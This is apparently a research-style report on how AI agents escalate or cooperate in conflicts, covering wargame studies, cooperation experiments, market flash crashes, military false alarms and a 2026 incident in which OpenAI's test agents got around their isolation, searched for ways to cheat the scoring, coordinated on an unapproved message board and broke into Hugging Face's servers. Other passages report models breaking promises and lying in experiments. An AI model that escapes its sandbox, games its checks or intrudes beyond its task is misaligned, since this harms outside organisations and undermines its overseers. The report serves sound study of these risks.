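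Jensen and colleagues gave language models the same escalation prompt five times, and all five answers matched only 43% of the time. This is a problem for the hope, from bargaining theory, that an AI system could prove it isn't bluffing by letting a rival examine a copy of it, because a copy that gives different answers to the same question proves little. The models might be more consistent under other conditions, since the test used a setting that allows random variation and shuffled the order of the options.

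The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often for North Korea, though the situations were otherwise identical. Jensen and colleagues note that such differences may be strategically appropriate and that their design can't settle this. But two rival governments that consulted the same model in the same crisis might get different advice just because of who they were. Pressure had a less consistent effect. When the researchers added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike, only three models chose nuclear options more often. This suggests that the alarming stories in Payne's games may have affected some models much more than others.

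### What a simulated war is evidence of

Panda and Reddie think it is a category error to treat games between language models as wargames, because wargames are a method for studying human judgement and people would still be in charge of any nuclear war today. In their view, games between models provide information only about models. League and Dawson agree that such games reveal more about models than about people, but they expect teams of people and AI systems to make strategic decisions in future, so they want to study both.

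Information about models is needed to judge the danger of conflict between AI systems, but it covers only part of the decision-making process. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In those states, a language model could influence such a decision only through the assessments and options that reach the leader. The most relevant game would have human leaders on both sides, each with a different model as an adviser, and a comparison group without advisers. None of the studies above had this design.

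Repeating a game does not remove bias from the results. League and Dawson compare it to weighing a steak while the butcher's thumb rests on the scale. A hundred weighings give a precise but wrong answer. Similarly, a thousand games with one model would measure very precisely how that model plays that game, but any bias would remain in the results.

A model may also be repeating history instead of thinking about the situation. When League and Dawson had models play Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the game. The reasons a model writes down don't settle whether it is doing this. Payne made the models write their reasoning before they chose, so that it could at least influence the choice, but in open-ended games GPT-5.2 kept describing how its position was getting worse and then did little about it.

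The remaining difficulty is connecting behaviour in games with behaviour in a real crisis. League and Dawson suggest comparing the models' moves with mathematically optimal play, historical crises and the moves of human players. These comparisons could expose a biased model, but they cannot show what people or AI systems would do at the top of the escalation ladder, because no two nuclear powers have ever reached it.

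## Laboratory experiments: do AI agents with different goals cooperate?

A wargame gives an AI system a story, a scoring rule and a list of moves together, so it is hard to tell which caused the result. Simpler experiments reduce a conflict to a few choices with known payoffs. In these experiments, AI agents with separate goals play for points, share a lake or negotiate a supply contract.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

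In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on four games in which a player can gain by not cooperating. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Player A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

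As in the earlier example of two states choosing whether to disarm, each player does better by defecting, no matter what the other does. Selfish players therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, a small Qwen model from Alibaba, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasons before it answers. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and ran each combination of models three times, which produced over 50,000 decisions. In single-round games with no extra rules, the newer models nearly always defected, even against copies of themselves. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four games.

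The instructions called for defection, so this result is weak evidence of how the models would behave with other goals. The researchers then changed the rules in four ways, each of which in theory allows selfish players to cooperate fully.

- *Repetition.* The same players meet again and again. After each round there is an 80% chance of another.
- *Reputation.* Players get new partners each round and can see how those partners behaved before.
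- *Mediation.* A player can let a mediator choose for it. The mediator's plan is public, and might be to cooperate if both players use it and defect otherwise.
- *Contracts.* The players agree in advance on payments that depend on what each of them does.

With an 80% chance of another round, a game lasts five rounds on average. Suppose B cooperates until A defects once, then defects in every later round. If A always cooperates, it can expect 5 × 2 = 10 points. If A defects from the start, it gets 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 3 + 4 = 7 on average. Even in a single round, a contract can make cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does. If a player who defects has to give the other 2 points, defecting against a cooperator yields 3 − 2 = 1 point, while cooperating yields 2. Against a defector, cooperating yields 0 + 2 = 2 points, while defecting yields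 1.

The agents themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use. The table gives the average payoff across all four games, on a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Rules | Share of the gain from cooperation |
|---|---|
| Single round, nothing added | 7% |
| Reputation, including the record of past partners | 23% |
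| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% |
| Repetition | 59% |
| Mediation | 70% |
| Contracts | 80% |

Reputation was surprisingly ineffective at encouraging cooperation. The models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record, so they had little to gain from building a good reputation. Each combination was run only three times, so differences between individual pairs of models mean little, but the averages are based on thousands of decisions.

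Repetition also helped in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which tested four recent models from three developers on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. But according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 defected for good after one bad round, even if its partner went back to cooperating. An agent that did this would turn a single accident into a permanent conflict. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were more forgiving than people.

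### A lake that runs out of fish

Many shared resources recover from moderate use but collapse if people overuse them. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that tests whether language models can manage such a resource. In its best-known version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish.

1. Each agent secretly decides how much to catch that month.
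2. Everyone learns what the others caught, and the agents discuss it.
3. The remaining fish double in number, up to the limit of 100 tons.
4. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the lake collapses and nobody can fish again.

If each agent catches 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and double to 100, so the agents can repeat this indefinitely. Each gets 120 tons over the twelve months of the simulation. Suppose each instead tries to catch 12 tons a month.

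| Month | Fish at the start | Total catch | Fish left | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The agents empty the lake in the third month, and each has caught only 12 + 12 + 8 = 32 tons. They could still have saved it after the first month by catching 6 tons each, which would have left 50 tons to grow back to 100. A single greedy agent can do the same damage. If four agents catch 10 tons each and the fifth catches 20, the total is again 60, and the lake is again empty in the third month. The greedy agent gets at most 60 tons, half of what it would have caught through restraint.

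Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, with five copies of the same model in each run. They ran each model five times with the lake, five with a shared pasture and five with a river that factories pollute. GPT-4o made the resource last the full twelve months in 8 of its 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7 and GPT-4 Turbo in 6. Most models never did, and Llama-3-70B used up the resource in the first month of every run.

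These collapses were mostly mistakes. Piatti and colleagues found that most of the models failed because they could not work out the long-term effects of their actions, and that the agents lasted much longer when asked to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. GovSim is therefore better evidence of the errors that Fearon's theory of war leaves out than of rational conflict. The models tested are also old by now.

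*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) applies the same idea to a shared energy supply and treats overuse as a failure of coordination. It calculates whether the group could have sustained its use at all, which distinguishes bad management from scarcity.

In another successor, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents make their own laws. After each catch, they discuss possible laws, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. A law can fine an agent for catching too much, move fish from one agent to another or expel an agent. In the hardest version, the lake can't feed all five through fishing alone. The agents readily wrote laws that would have saved the group by expelling someone, but almost always voted them down. Governments might face a similar problem with a peace plan that requires one of them to give up something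 vital.

### Negotiating on someone else's behalf

Fearon's theory predicts that private information can prevent a settlement. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studied a business version of this problem, in which only the buyer knows how strong demand for a product is. The buyer and seller take turns proposing a quantity and a payment, and the deal loses value with each round. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations.

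The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time, but they took three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for perfectly rational negotiators. The delay lost them between 21% and 34% of the possible gains. Liang and Xu call this a stress test, since software doesn't really grow impatient.

The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19% of negotiations. The strongest never did.

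How patient each agent was told to be had the most influence on how the gains were divided, explaining 90% of the variation that the experiment produced. Controllers can choose this freely, so a company that urgently needs a deal can tell its agent to bargain as though it had plenty of time. If both sides do this, talks are likely to drag on, since bargaining took longer when the cost of delay was removed from the instructions. This resembles the problem of incompatible commitments, in which each controller has a reason to make its own agent tough, but both suffer if both do it.

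These negotiations were much easier than a dispute over territory. The agents knew the formulas for each side's profit and the probability of each level of demand, and the only consequence of failing to agree was having no deal. The high rate of agreement therefore shows that agents can reach a settlement despite private information when the rest of the situation is clear.

### Broken promises and threats

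*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine AI models would keep a public promise that they could secretly break, using six games for three to five players. In each scenario, the researchers told one model what it had supposedly announced and what the other players had announced, then asked it to choose its real action. They asked five times and took the most common answer. The models broke the promise in 56.6% of scenarios, and the rate ranged from 29% for a small Qwen model to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

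Some of these broken promises were harmless. In one game, three people share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish between them. Suppose the model has announced that it will catch three and the others have announced two each. If it catches five, it breaks its promise, but the total is nine and nobody else loses anything. The models took 73% of the chances to gain by breaking a promise without harming the group. They also took 38% of the chances to gain only at the group's expense, which is more worrying for a peace agreement.

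Shi and colleagues assigned these promises to the models instead of letting them make their own, so that every model would face the same choices. They also told the models to maximise their payout. They argue that a model which breaks an assigned promise would probably also break one it made itself. But a model that could choose its promise might choose one it meant to keep.

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents played a game about sustainability in which they could also attack each other, and they announced their own plans for the next turn. These announcements were false 44% of the time when the rules did not permit lying and 65% of the time when they did. In most of the false ones, the agent either didn't carry out a threat or attacked a different target from the one it had named. Agents rarely promised peace and then attacked, doing so in 0.4% to 2% of announcements.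 An agent may drop a threat because the threat worked or because its situation changed, so the figures probably overstate deliberate deceit. Empty threats are still dangerous, because opponents learn to ignore real ones.

AI agents don't seem to need deceit to negotiate well. *PieArena* (2026) had models negotiate with each other and used an AI judge to detect lies. It found a lie rate of 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and 11% for Grok 4, but Grok 4 still got competitive results.

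When Oesterheld and colleagues were preparing their tests of surrogate goals, they found that some models seemed never to give in to threats, but others, including strong ones, gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. They suggest that people in ordinary text rarely make a threat without reason to think it will work, so a model may assume that even an absurd threat matters. The researchers rewrote the instructions to get more sensible behaviour, so their final results don't show how often models give in by default. Either extreme would be harmful in a crisis, because an agent that never gives in will sometimes suffer the threatened attack, and one that gives in to anything will attract more threats.

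### Do more capable models cooperate more?

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, newer models cooperate less than older ones. Some earlier studies attributed this to training models to reason, but Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models without reasoning also defected.

The pattern reverses when cooperating benefits the agent itself. With a mediator available, GPT-4o obtained only 24% of the gain from cooperation, while Claude and both versions of Gemini obtained about 86%. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one choice was better but still picked at random to be unpredictable. In GovSim, only the larger models sustained the shared resource. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the strongest models captured 98.9% of the possible gains before subtracting losses from delay, compared with 91% for the weakest.

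Greater capability therefore seems to make agents better at pursuing whatever their instructions and the rules reward. This helps when both sides would gain from a settlement and can rely on each other to keep it. But if striking first has a large advantage, a more capable agent may recognize sooner that it would benefit from attacking.

Greater capability does not always bring a larger share of the gains. In Project Deal, an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents traded employees' belongings, more capable versions of Claude got better prices. But when Liang and Xu paired the best models from different developers, Alibaba's highly capable model did worst as a seller, keeping only 27% of the gains.

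### Do models from different developers do worse together?

There is no clear evidence that AI agents with different goals cooperate. GovSim used copies of one model in each run, and the main results of *CoopEval* average groups of copies together with mixed groups. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users repeatedly switching to the models that earned the most points. In repeated games, cooperation rose from 59% to 99%. This could mean that less varied groups cooperate better, but the rise could also be due to the weakest models dropping out. In one example with contracts, three of the six models dropped out, and the remaining three still came from different companies (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI).

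In Liang and Xu's study, the split of the gains between buyer and seller depended on which company had developed the models. When two copies of a model negotiated, the buyer got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. When models from different developers negotiated, swapping their roles as buyer and seller changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. Two governments that bought their negotiating agents from different companies might therefore get unequal deals for reasons neither understood, and the one with the worse deal might later resent it.

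Differences in agents' goals and habits may matter more for cooperation than which developer made them. Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer that cared only about its own profit to a group of four agents that had already learned to share. All five were copies of GPT-4o. The share of runs in which the resource survived fell from 53% (8 runs) to 33% (5 runs), and the average catch nearly halved. With so few runs, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that copies of one model won't necessarily cooperate when their controllers want different things. Agents with the same goals can also have conflicting habits, as did the two driving models that Hammond and colleagues trained on different countries' traffic rules.

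### Do communication, reputation and contracts help?

Communication helps when the agents mainly need to understand their common interest. In GovSim, letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%, and they mostly negotiated how much to catch. But they could also see every month how much the others had caught. The broken promises in Shi and colleagues' experiment suggest that communication helps less when agents can't check what the others say.

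Reputation helped much less than theory predicts, and more information about other players' pasts made it less effective. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that models handle long histories badly. They add that people may have a similar limitation, since they often judge reputations by simple rules.

Contracts worked best, partly because one good proposal is enough for the whole group. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of the contracts the models proposed would have made cooperation the best choice whatever the other player did. Once a contract won the vote, the players nearly always accepted it. But the game software collected the payments, so no player could sign a contract and then refuse to pay.

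### From the laboratory to a crisis between states

A model that plays badly in these experiments loses only points or simulated fish, so they can't show whether it would be more careful or more aggressive if lives were at stake. The instructions also give the payoffs, whereas governments in a crisis disagree about who would win a war and how much each side would suffer. All the agents in GovSim have the same role and the same right to use the resource, as *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) notes, but real states are rarely so equal.

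Expecting few further interactions could remove one of the main reasons to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the threat of permanent retaliation makes cooperation worthwhile only if the chance of another round is above 50%. At 40%, constant cooperation is worth about 3.3 points and immediate betrayal about 3.7. Leaders who think the next move will settle a conflict for good are in this position. Tewolde and colleagues tried chances of 70%, 80% and 90% and found little difference in the effect of repetition, but all three are well above the 50% threshold.

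The result about contracts is the hardest to apply to conflicts between governments, because no court can force a nuclear-armed state to pay. AI agents might still help diplomats find terms that both sides prefer to fighting, but it would be harder to replace the automatic payments with something that hostile governments trust.

None of these experiments required a person to approve each move. Human approval would prevent some of the failures. An official who checked the arithmetic could reject a contract that loses money, or notice that a catch of 12 tons will empty the lake. Approval would help less against a rival's false promise, because the official might have no better way to check it than the agent does. Software can finish three rounds of bargaining in minutes, but they could take days if ministers on both sides have to consider every offer, and the armies would continue to prepare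 during that time.

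## Deployed systems: what happens when automated systems of different owners meet

In financial markets, rival firms' programs trade with each other without a person approving each trade. The best-known failure of this arrangement is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within half an hour.

### The flash crash, minute by minute

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators of futures and shares. It begins with the E-Mini, a contract whose value follows an index of 500 large American companies. Investors were already nervous that day because of the Greek debt crisis. By 2:30 pm, the value of orders waiting to buy E-Minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

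At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the shares it owned. The program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and it finished in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had sold partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

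| Time (New York) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts to sell. Many of the first buyers are high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell at very high speed. |
| 2:41–2:44 | The high-frequency traders, which have accumulated about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them. The price falls by about 3%. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders pass contracts back and forth. They trade over 27,000 but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls by another 1.7%. |
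| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the exchange stops trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and then rises. |
| 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling, in a rising market. |

The 9% rule made the fund's program respond to the other programs. If trading rose from 20,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, the program's sales target for the next minute would rise from 1,800 to 9,000, even if most of the extra trades were the same contracts being resold repeatedly. The rule treated heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers, even though buyers were disappearing.

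The program's own sales also added to the volume. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*, a 2010 commentary on the official findings, describes a loop in which selling raised the volume and the higher volume sped up the selling. As a rough calculation, if each contract the program sells changes hands k times within a minute, selling S contracts creates a volume of kS, and the program's next target is 0.09kS. The loop can sustain itself if this is more than S, which happens when k is above about 11. Traders kept the loop going by reselling within seconds, and a few buyers who kept what they bought would have stopped it.

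By the end, small sales could move the price. Duffy (2010), who chaired the company that owns the exchange, told the US Senate that the index contract fell 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in the last half-second before the pause, on sales of only 1,100 contracts.

### A pause that helped and pauses that hurt

The exchange's safeguard pauses trading when the next trades would move the price too far, which for the E-Mini meant six points. During the pause, traders can still enter, change or withdraw orders, and the market then reopens with an auction. On 6 May, a five-second pause was enough for some of the selling pressure to ease and for buyers to return.

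A second crisis was beginning in the shares of individual companies. Many trading firms had built automatic pauses into their programs so that people could check the situation before trading continued, and at about 2:45 these pauses took effect. Staff had to work out whether the prices were real and whether the exchanges would later cancel the trades. Some feared that there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew from the market altogether.

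Because these firms had paused trading, some sellers had no buyers. The only offers left were placeholders that no one had expected to be used, so some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The firms' separate pauses thus contributed to this second crisis, even though the shared pause had helped to end the first. By 3:00 most shares were back to normal prices, and the main indices closed about 3% down.

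That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price at least 60% away from the share's 2:40 price. This covered over 20,000 trades, many from orders by ordinary investors. Sales at half the 2:40 price were not cancelled, so those sellers had to bear the loss. On 10 June the SEC approved "circuit breakers" for the shares in the index, which required all exchanges to pause trading in a share if its price moved by 10% or more within five minutes.

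### The dispute about the cause

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined E-Mini trades on 6 May and the three days before, and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. These traders and the slower middlemen together never held more than 6,000 contracts during the four days, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000. On this view, the two groups could not absorb such a large order, so the price had to fall until other buyers came in.

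This account is compatible with most of the official one, which also describes the fast trading as typical of these firms. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the regulators relied partly on an early version of the same analysis. Other researchers disagree about the details. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program never placed orders that would execute immediately, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were of that kind. Easley and colleagues found signs of abnormal trading hours before the crash.

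If Kirilenko and colleagues are right, the crash is weaker evidence that automated systems provoke each other into behaving abnormally. A single large order may explain much of the fall. But their finding also means that high-frequency traders' programs could take part in the crash without malfunctioning. The programs behaved on Thursday as they had on Wednesday, when that behaviour was harmless, so a firm that tested its program only on ordinary days would have seen nothing wrong. Researchers don't have the firms' programs, so they can't rerun the afternoon without the fund's order to measure how much the interaction added to the fall.

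### A book for $23.7 million

A much simpler example of feedback between programs involved two booksellers on Amazon in 2011. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how a researcher in Eisen's laboratory tried to buy a textbook on fly genetics. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies was listed at $1,730,045.91.

Each seller had a program that set its price from the other's. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), a seller called profnath charged 99.83% of the price of its competitor, bordeebook, which in turn charged about 127% of profnath's. One full round therefore multiplied both prices by

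0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268,

and ten more increases by bordeebook took its price from about $2.2 million to $23,698,655.93. If both sellers had undercut each other by 0.17% instead, both prices would have drifted down towards zero. Neither rule set off the spiral alone, because what mattered was whether the product of the two numbers was above or below one.

This spiral went on for days because nobody was watching. It ended when someone at profnath noticed and cut the price to $106.23. As Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million* recounts, bordeebook's program then automatically lowered its own price to $134.97. One seller could end the spiral alone because the other's program followed price cuts as well as increases. If two armies' systems matched every increase in the other's readiness but not every decrease, neither army could end an escalation this way by lowering its own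 readiness.

The booksellers and the trading firms had different aims, and none of them wanted the result. In both cases, automated systems on every side reacted to each other. This fits the general argument about conflict between AI systems well, except that the harm was financial or trivial and the programs followed fixed rules. A modern AI agent might detect that a million-dollar price for a textbook is a mistake. It might also react to a competitor in more complicated ways that its owner would find harder to foresee.

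### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, far more capable AI agents, which OpenAI was testing, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says no human directed the agents to do this.

The agents were taking a hacking test, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Each had to break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden data as proof. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some were impossible. The agents rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other, but they got around both restrictions.

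Investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI finding out how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 took part in the attack.

OpenAI's technical report says that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also used an account at a second company and broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intruders reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials, but that the company found no sign they had tampered with the models it offers to the public.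 Hugging Face had to rebuild some machines and replace the stolen credentials.

The attack did not help the agents. They had already worked out how to produce the data they needed, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it, which OpenAI's version of the test did not do. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on their search for solutions online.

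Both sides used AI, but only one used it to attack. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion by using a language model to sort through security alerts. Its analysis agents then reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial models for this analysis, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. The company's account describes no counterattack, so the two sides' systems did not drive each other to escalate.

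The attack did escalate within the attacking group, as agents shared what they had found, gave each other tasks and adopted each other's goals. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it recognised that its instructions did not cover an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. All of these agents had the same controller, so this is closer to escalation within one side than to a conflict between two.

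OpenAI did not stop the attack. METR says the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but METR does not know why so many ended then. Hugging Face removed the intruders' remaining access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. On 27 June, for example, OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity to the same test but advised that there was no need to stop it.

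These accounts are limited because OpenAI was investigating itself and METR did not check OpenAI's report. METR also had to leave much of its own analysis to AI agents that it says are often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from what METR published. The test conditions also matter, because OpenAI later found that its agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they had the instructions and software that surround its public products. That is reassuring about use by ordinary customers, but less so about use by armed forces, which might well want hacking agents without those restrictions.

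### When the controller does not know

The attack on Hugging Face differs from a conflict between obedient systems because the agents were not doing what OpenAI wanted. OpenAI itself calls their behaviour misaligned. But the days after the attack are also relevant to obedient systems, because they show how little a controller may know about what its agents have done.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its own network on 19 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack, it found that its agents held credentials stolen from Hugging Face. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the day after.

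Suppose that a state's AI agents had broken into a rival's military network instead. If the rival had asked about it during that week, the state would have sincerely but wrongly denied responsibility. Fearon's theory of war assumes that each side at least knows its own secrets. Here the state would not have known what its own agents had done, so even a completely honest answer would have misled the rival. If the rival later learned that the state's agents were responsible, it would also have to decide whether to believe that nobody had ordered the attack. The models in Payne's nuclear wargames treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate, and a government might do the same.

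Hugging Face was not the only case. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had by then documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. These incidents make it likely that agents will again enter other organisations' systems without orders. They are much weaker evidence of whether two organisations' agents would provoke each other, because that requires a target whose agents retaliate.

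None of these cases combines capable agents with opponents that respond in kind. The trading and pricing programs reacted to those of other companies, but they were very simple. The agents of 2026 could plan a campaign, but the defenders they faced only investigated and made repairs.

### From a flash crash to a "flash war"

Some military AI researchers fear a "flash war", in which automated forces escalate as quickly as the trading programs did. The two cases are similar in some respects. The E-Mini lost more than 5% of its value between 2:41 and 2:45:27, which left people little time to understand the problem or agree on a response. The market was also already under strain, as two states would be in a crisis. And the fund's rule did not take account of the price, much as an air-defence system's rules might not take account of negotiations under way.

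But a war could not be stopped the way the crash was. Every E-Mini trade goes through one exchange, so the exchange could stop all the programs at once, including those of firms that would have preferred to continue. No authority has this power over two armies. The United Nations Security Council can demand a ceasefire but cannot disable either side's missiles.

A state could build a pause into its own systems, but pausing alone may give its enemy an opening, whereas a trading firm that pauses alone loses some profit. The enemy may also misread the pause. If North's radars went quiet, South might think North was fixing a fault or hiding the start of an attack. Sensible pauses can also do harm together, as in the second half of the flash crash, when each firm had a good reason to stop trading but the market was worse off once many of them did.

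Markets can also undo some of the damage, as the exchanges did when they cancelled more than 20,000 trades within hours, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. This difference matters less at the start of a crisis, when militaries can still reverse their steps by returning aircraft to their usual bases or taking the fuel out of missiles. A pause would therefore be most useful before the first deaths, but automated systems reacting quickly to each other could make that period very short.

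Falling prices also tend to correct themselves, because they attract buyers. During the crash, investors who wanted to hold E-Minis bought about ten times as many as in the same 13 minutes on the previous three days. Their purchases were too small to stop the fall, but such buyers helped the market recover once trading resumed. Fear of destruction may restrain states in a similar way. But if striking first brings a large advantage, each step towards war gives both sides more reason to attack, and there is no equivalent of these buyers to counteract the escalation.

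In other ways a flash war is less likely than a flash crash. Firms let their programs trade without approval, while most nuclear-armed states have said that people will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Armies also can't fight with physical weapons at the pace of the high-frequency traders, who exchanged over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds. Ships and troops take hours or days to move.

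Cyberattacks are the closest military equivalent to automated trading, because they need no physical movement and software can carry out every step. The attack on Hugging Face involved thousands of actions over a single weekend, and the company concluded that defenders need AI to keep up. So far, defenders have used AI to detect and analyze attacks. If they also let their agents strike back at the apparent source of an attack without waiting for a person to confirm it, the systems on both sides could react to each other as the trading programs did. A counterattack in July 2026 could have hit the wrong target, because the attacking agents worked partly through other people's accounts and computers.

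## The military record: false alarms, automation and language models in use

Armed forces relied on automatic warning systems decades before language models existed. Two Soviet systems from the 1980s still come up in most debates about AI and nuclear weapons.

### The false alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre of Oko, a Soviet satellite network that watched for missile launches. Oko's computers signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov was supposed to relay such a warning to his superiors at once. He suspected a false alarm and waited for other evidence of an attack, but none came. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected off high clouds, and the computers had classified it as missiles.

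Petrov later said that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he distrusted the system because it was new. Neither consideration was in the satellite data, and the computers could not assess whether such an attack made sense.

Petrov often gets the credit for preventing a nuclear war, but it is hard to know what would have happened if he had passed the warning on. His superiors might have doubted it too, and one officer's good judgement is weak evidence of how another would have behaved. The incident became public only in the 1990s, so similar incidents may still be secret.

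### Perimeter

The Soviet Union put Perimeter into service in 1985, in case an American strike killed its leaders before they could order retaliation. Former Soviet officers have described it roughly as follows.

1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as tremors, flashes and radiation.
3. The system checks whether its links to the General Staff still work.
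4. If there have been explosions and the links are dead, the authority to launch passes to a few officers in a protected bunker.
5. If those officers give the order, special rockets fly across the country and transmit launch commands to the surviving missiles.

By most accounts, Soviet planners considered a version of Perimeter without the officers and rejected it. But the officers in the bunker would have been much less able than Petrov to tell whether an alarm was false. He could wait for radar to confirm or contradict the satellites, whereas they would have had only Perimeter's own readings and a dead telephone line. Having a person approve a launch is a weak safeguard if that person has no independent way to check the alarm.

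Perimeter may also have made a mistaken launch less likely. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, argued that a leader with an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait, because retaliation would follow if the warning was correct. Without it, the leader might have felt he had to launch before the missiles arrived. Automation can therefore give leaders more time to decide as well as less, though in this case only by making them depend on the system's sensors.

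### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) disclosed the episode on CNN on 18 September, citing the reporters' sources.

1. The Hawaii-based Special Operations Command Pacific had intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of what it was carrying.
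2. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about this intelligence.
3. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications, and wrongly identified the cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme.
4. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.
5. The report circulated across the military, and forces moved to intercept the ship.
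6. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the intelligence more closely, discovered the chatbot's role and realised that the report was wrong.

All the sources are anonymous. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that four sources told CNN the military had moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Only one source said the report "almost started a war".

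CNN could not determine what the cargo really was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that it is also unclear whether the analyst knew the chatbot had added its own interpretation, or what checks anyone made before the report reached the people planning the operation.

The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. Later on 18 September it defended its "rigorous verification" of intelligence and said it was integrating new technology responsibly, according to Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026). These assurances do not explain how the report got as far as it did.

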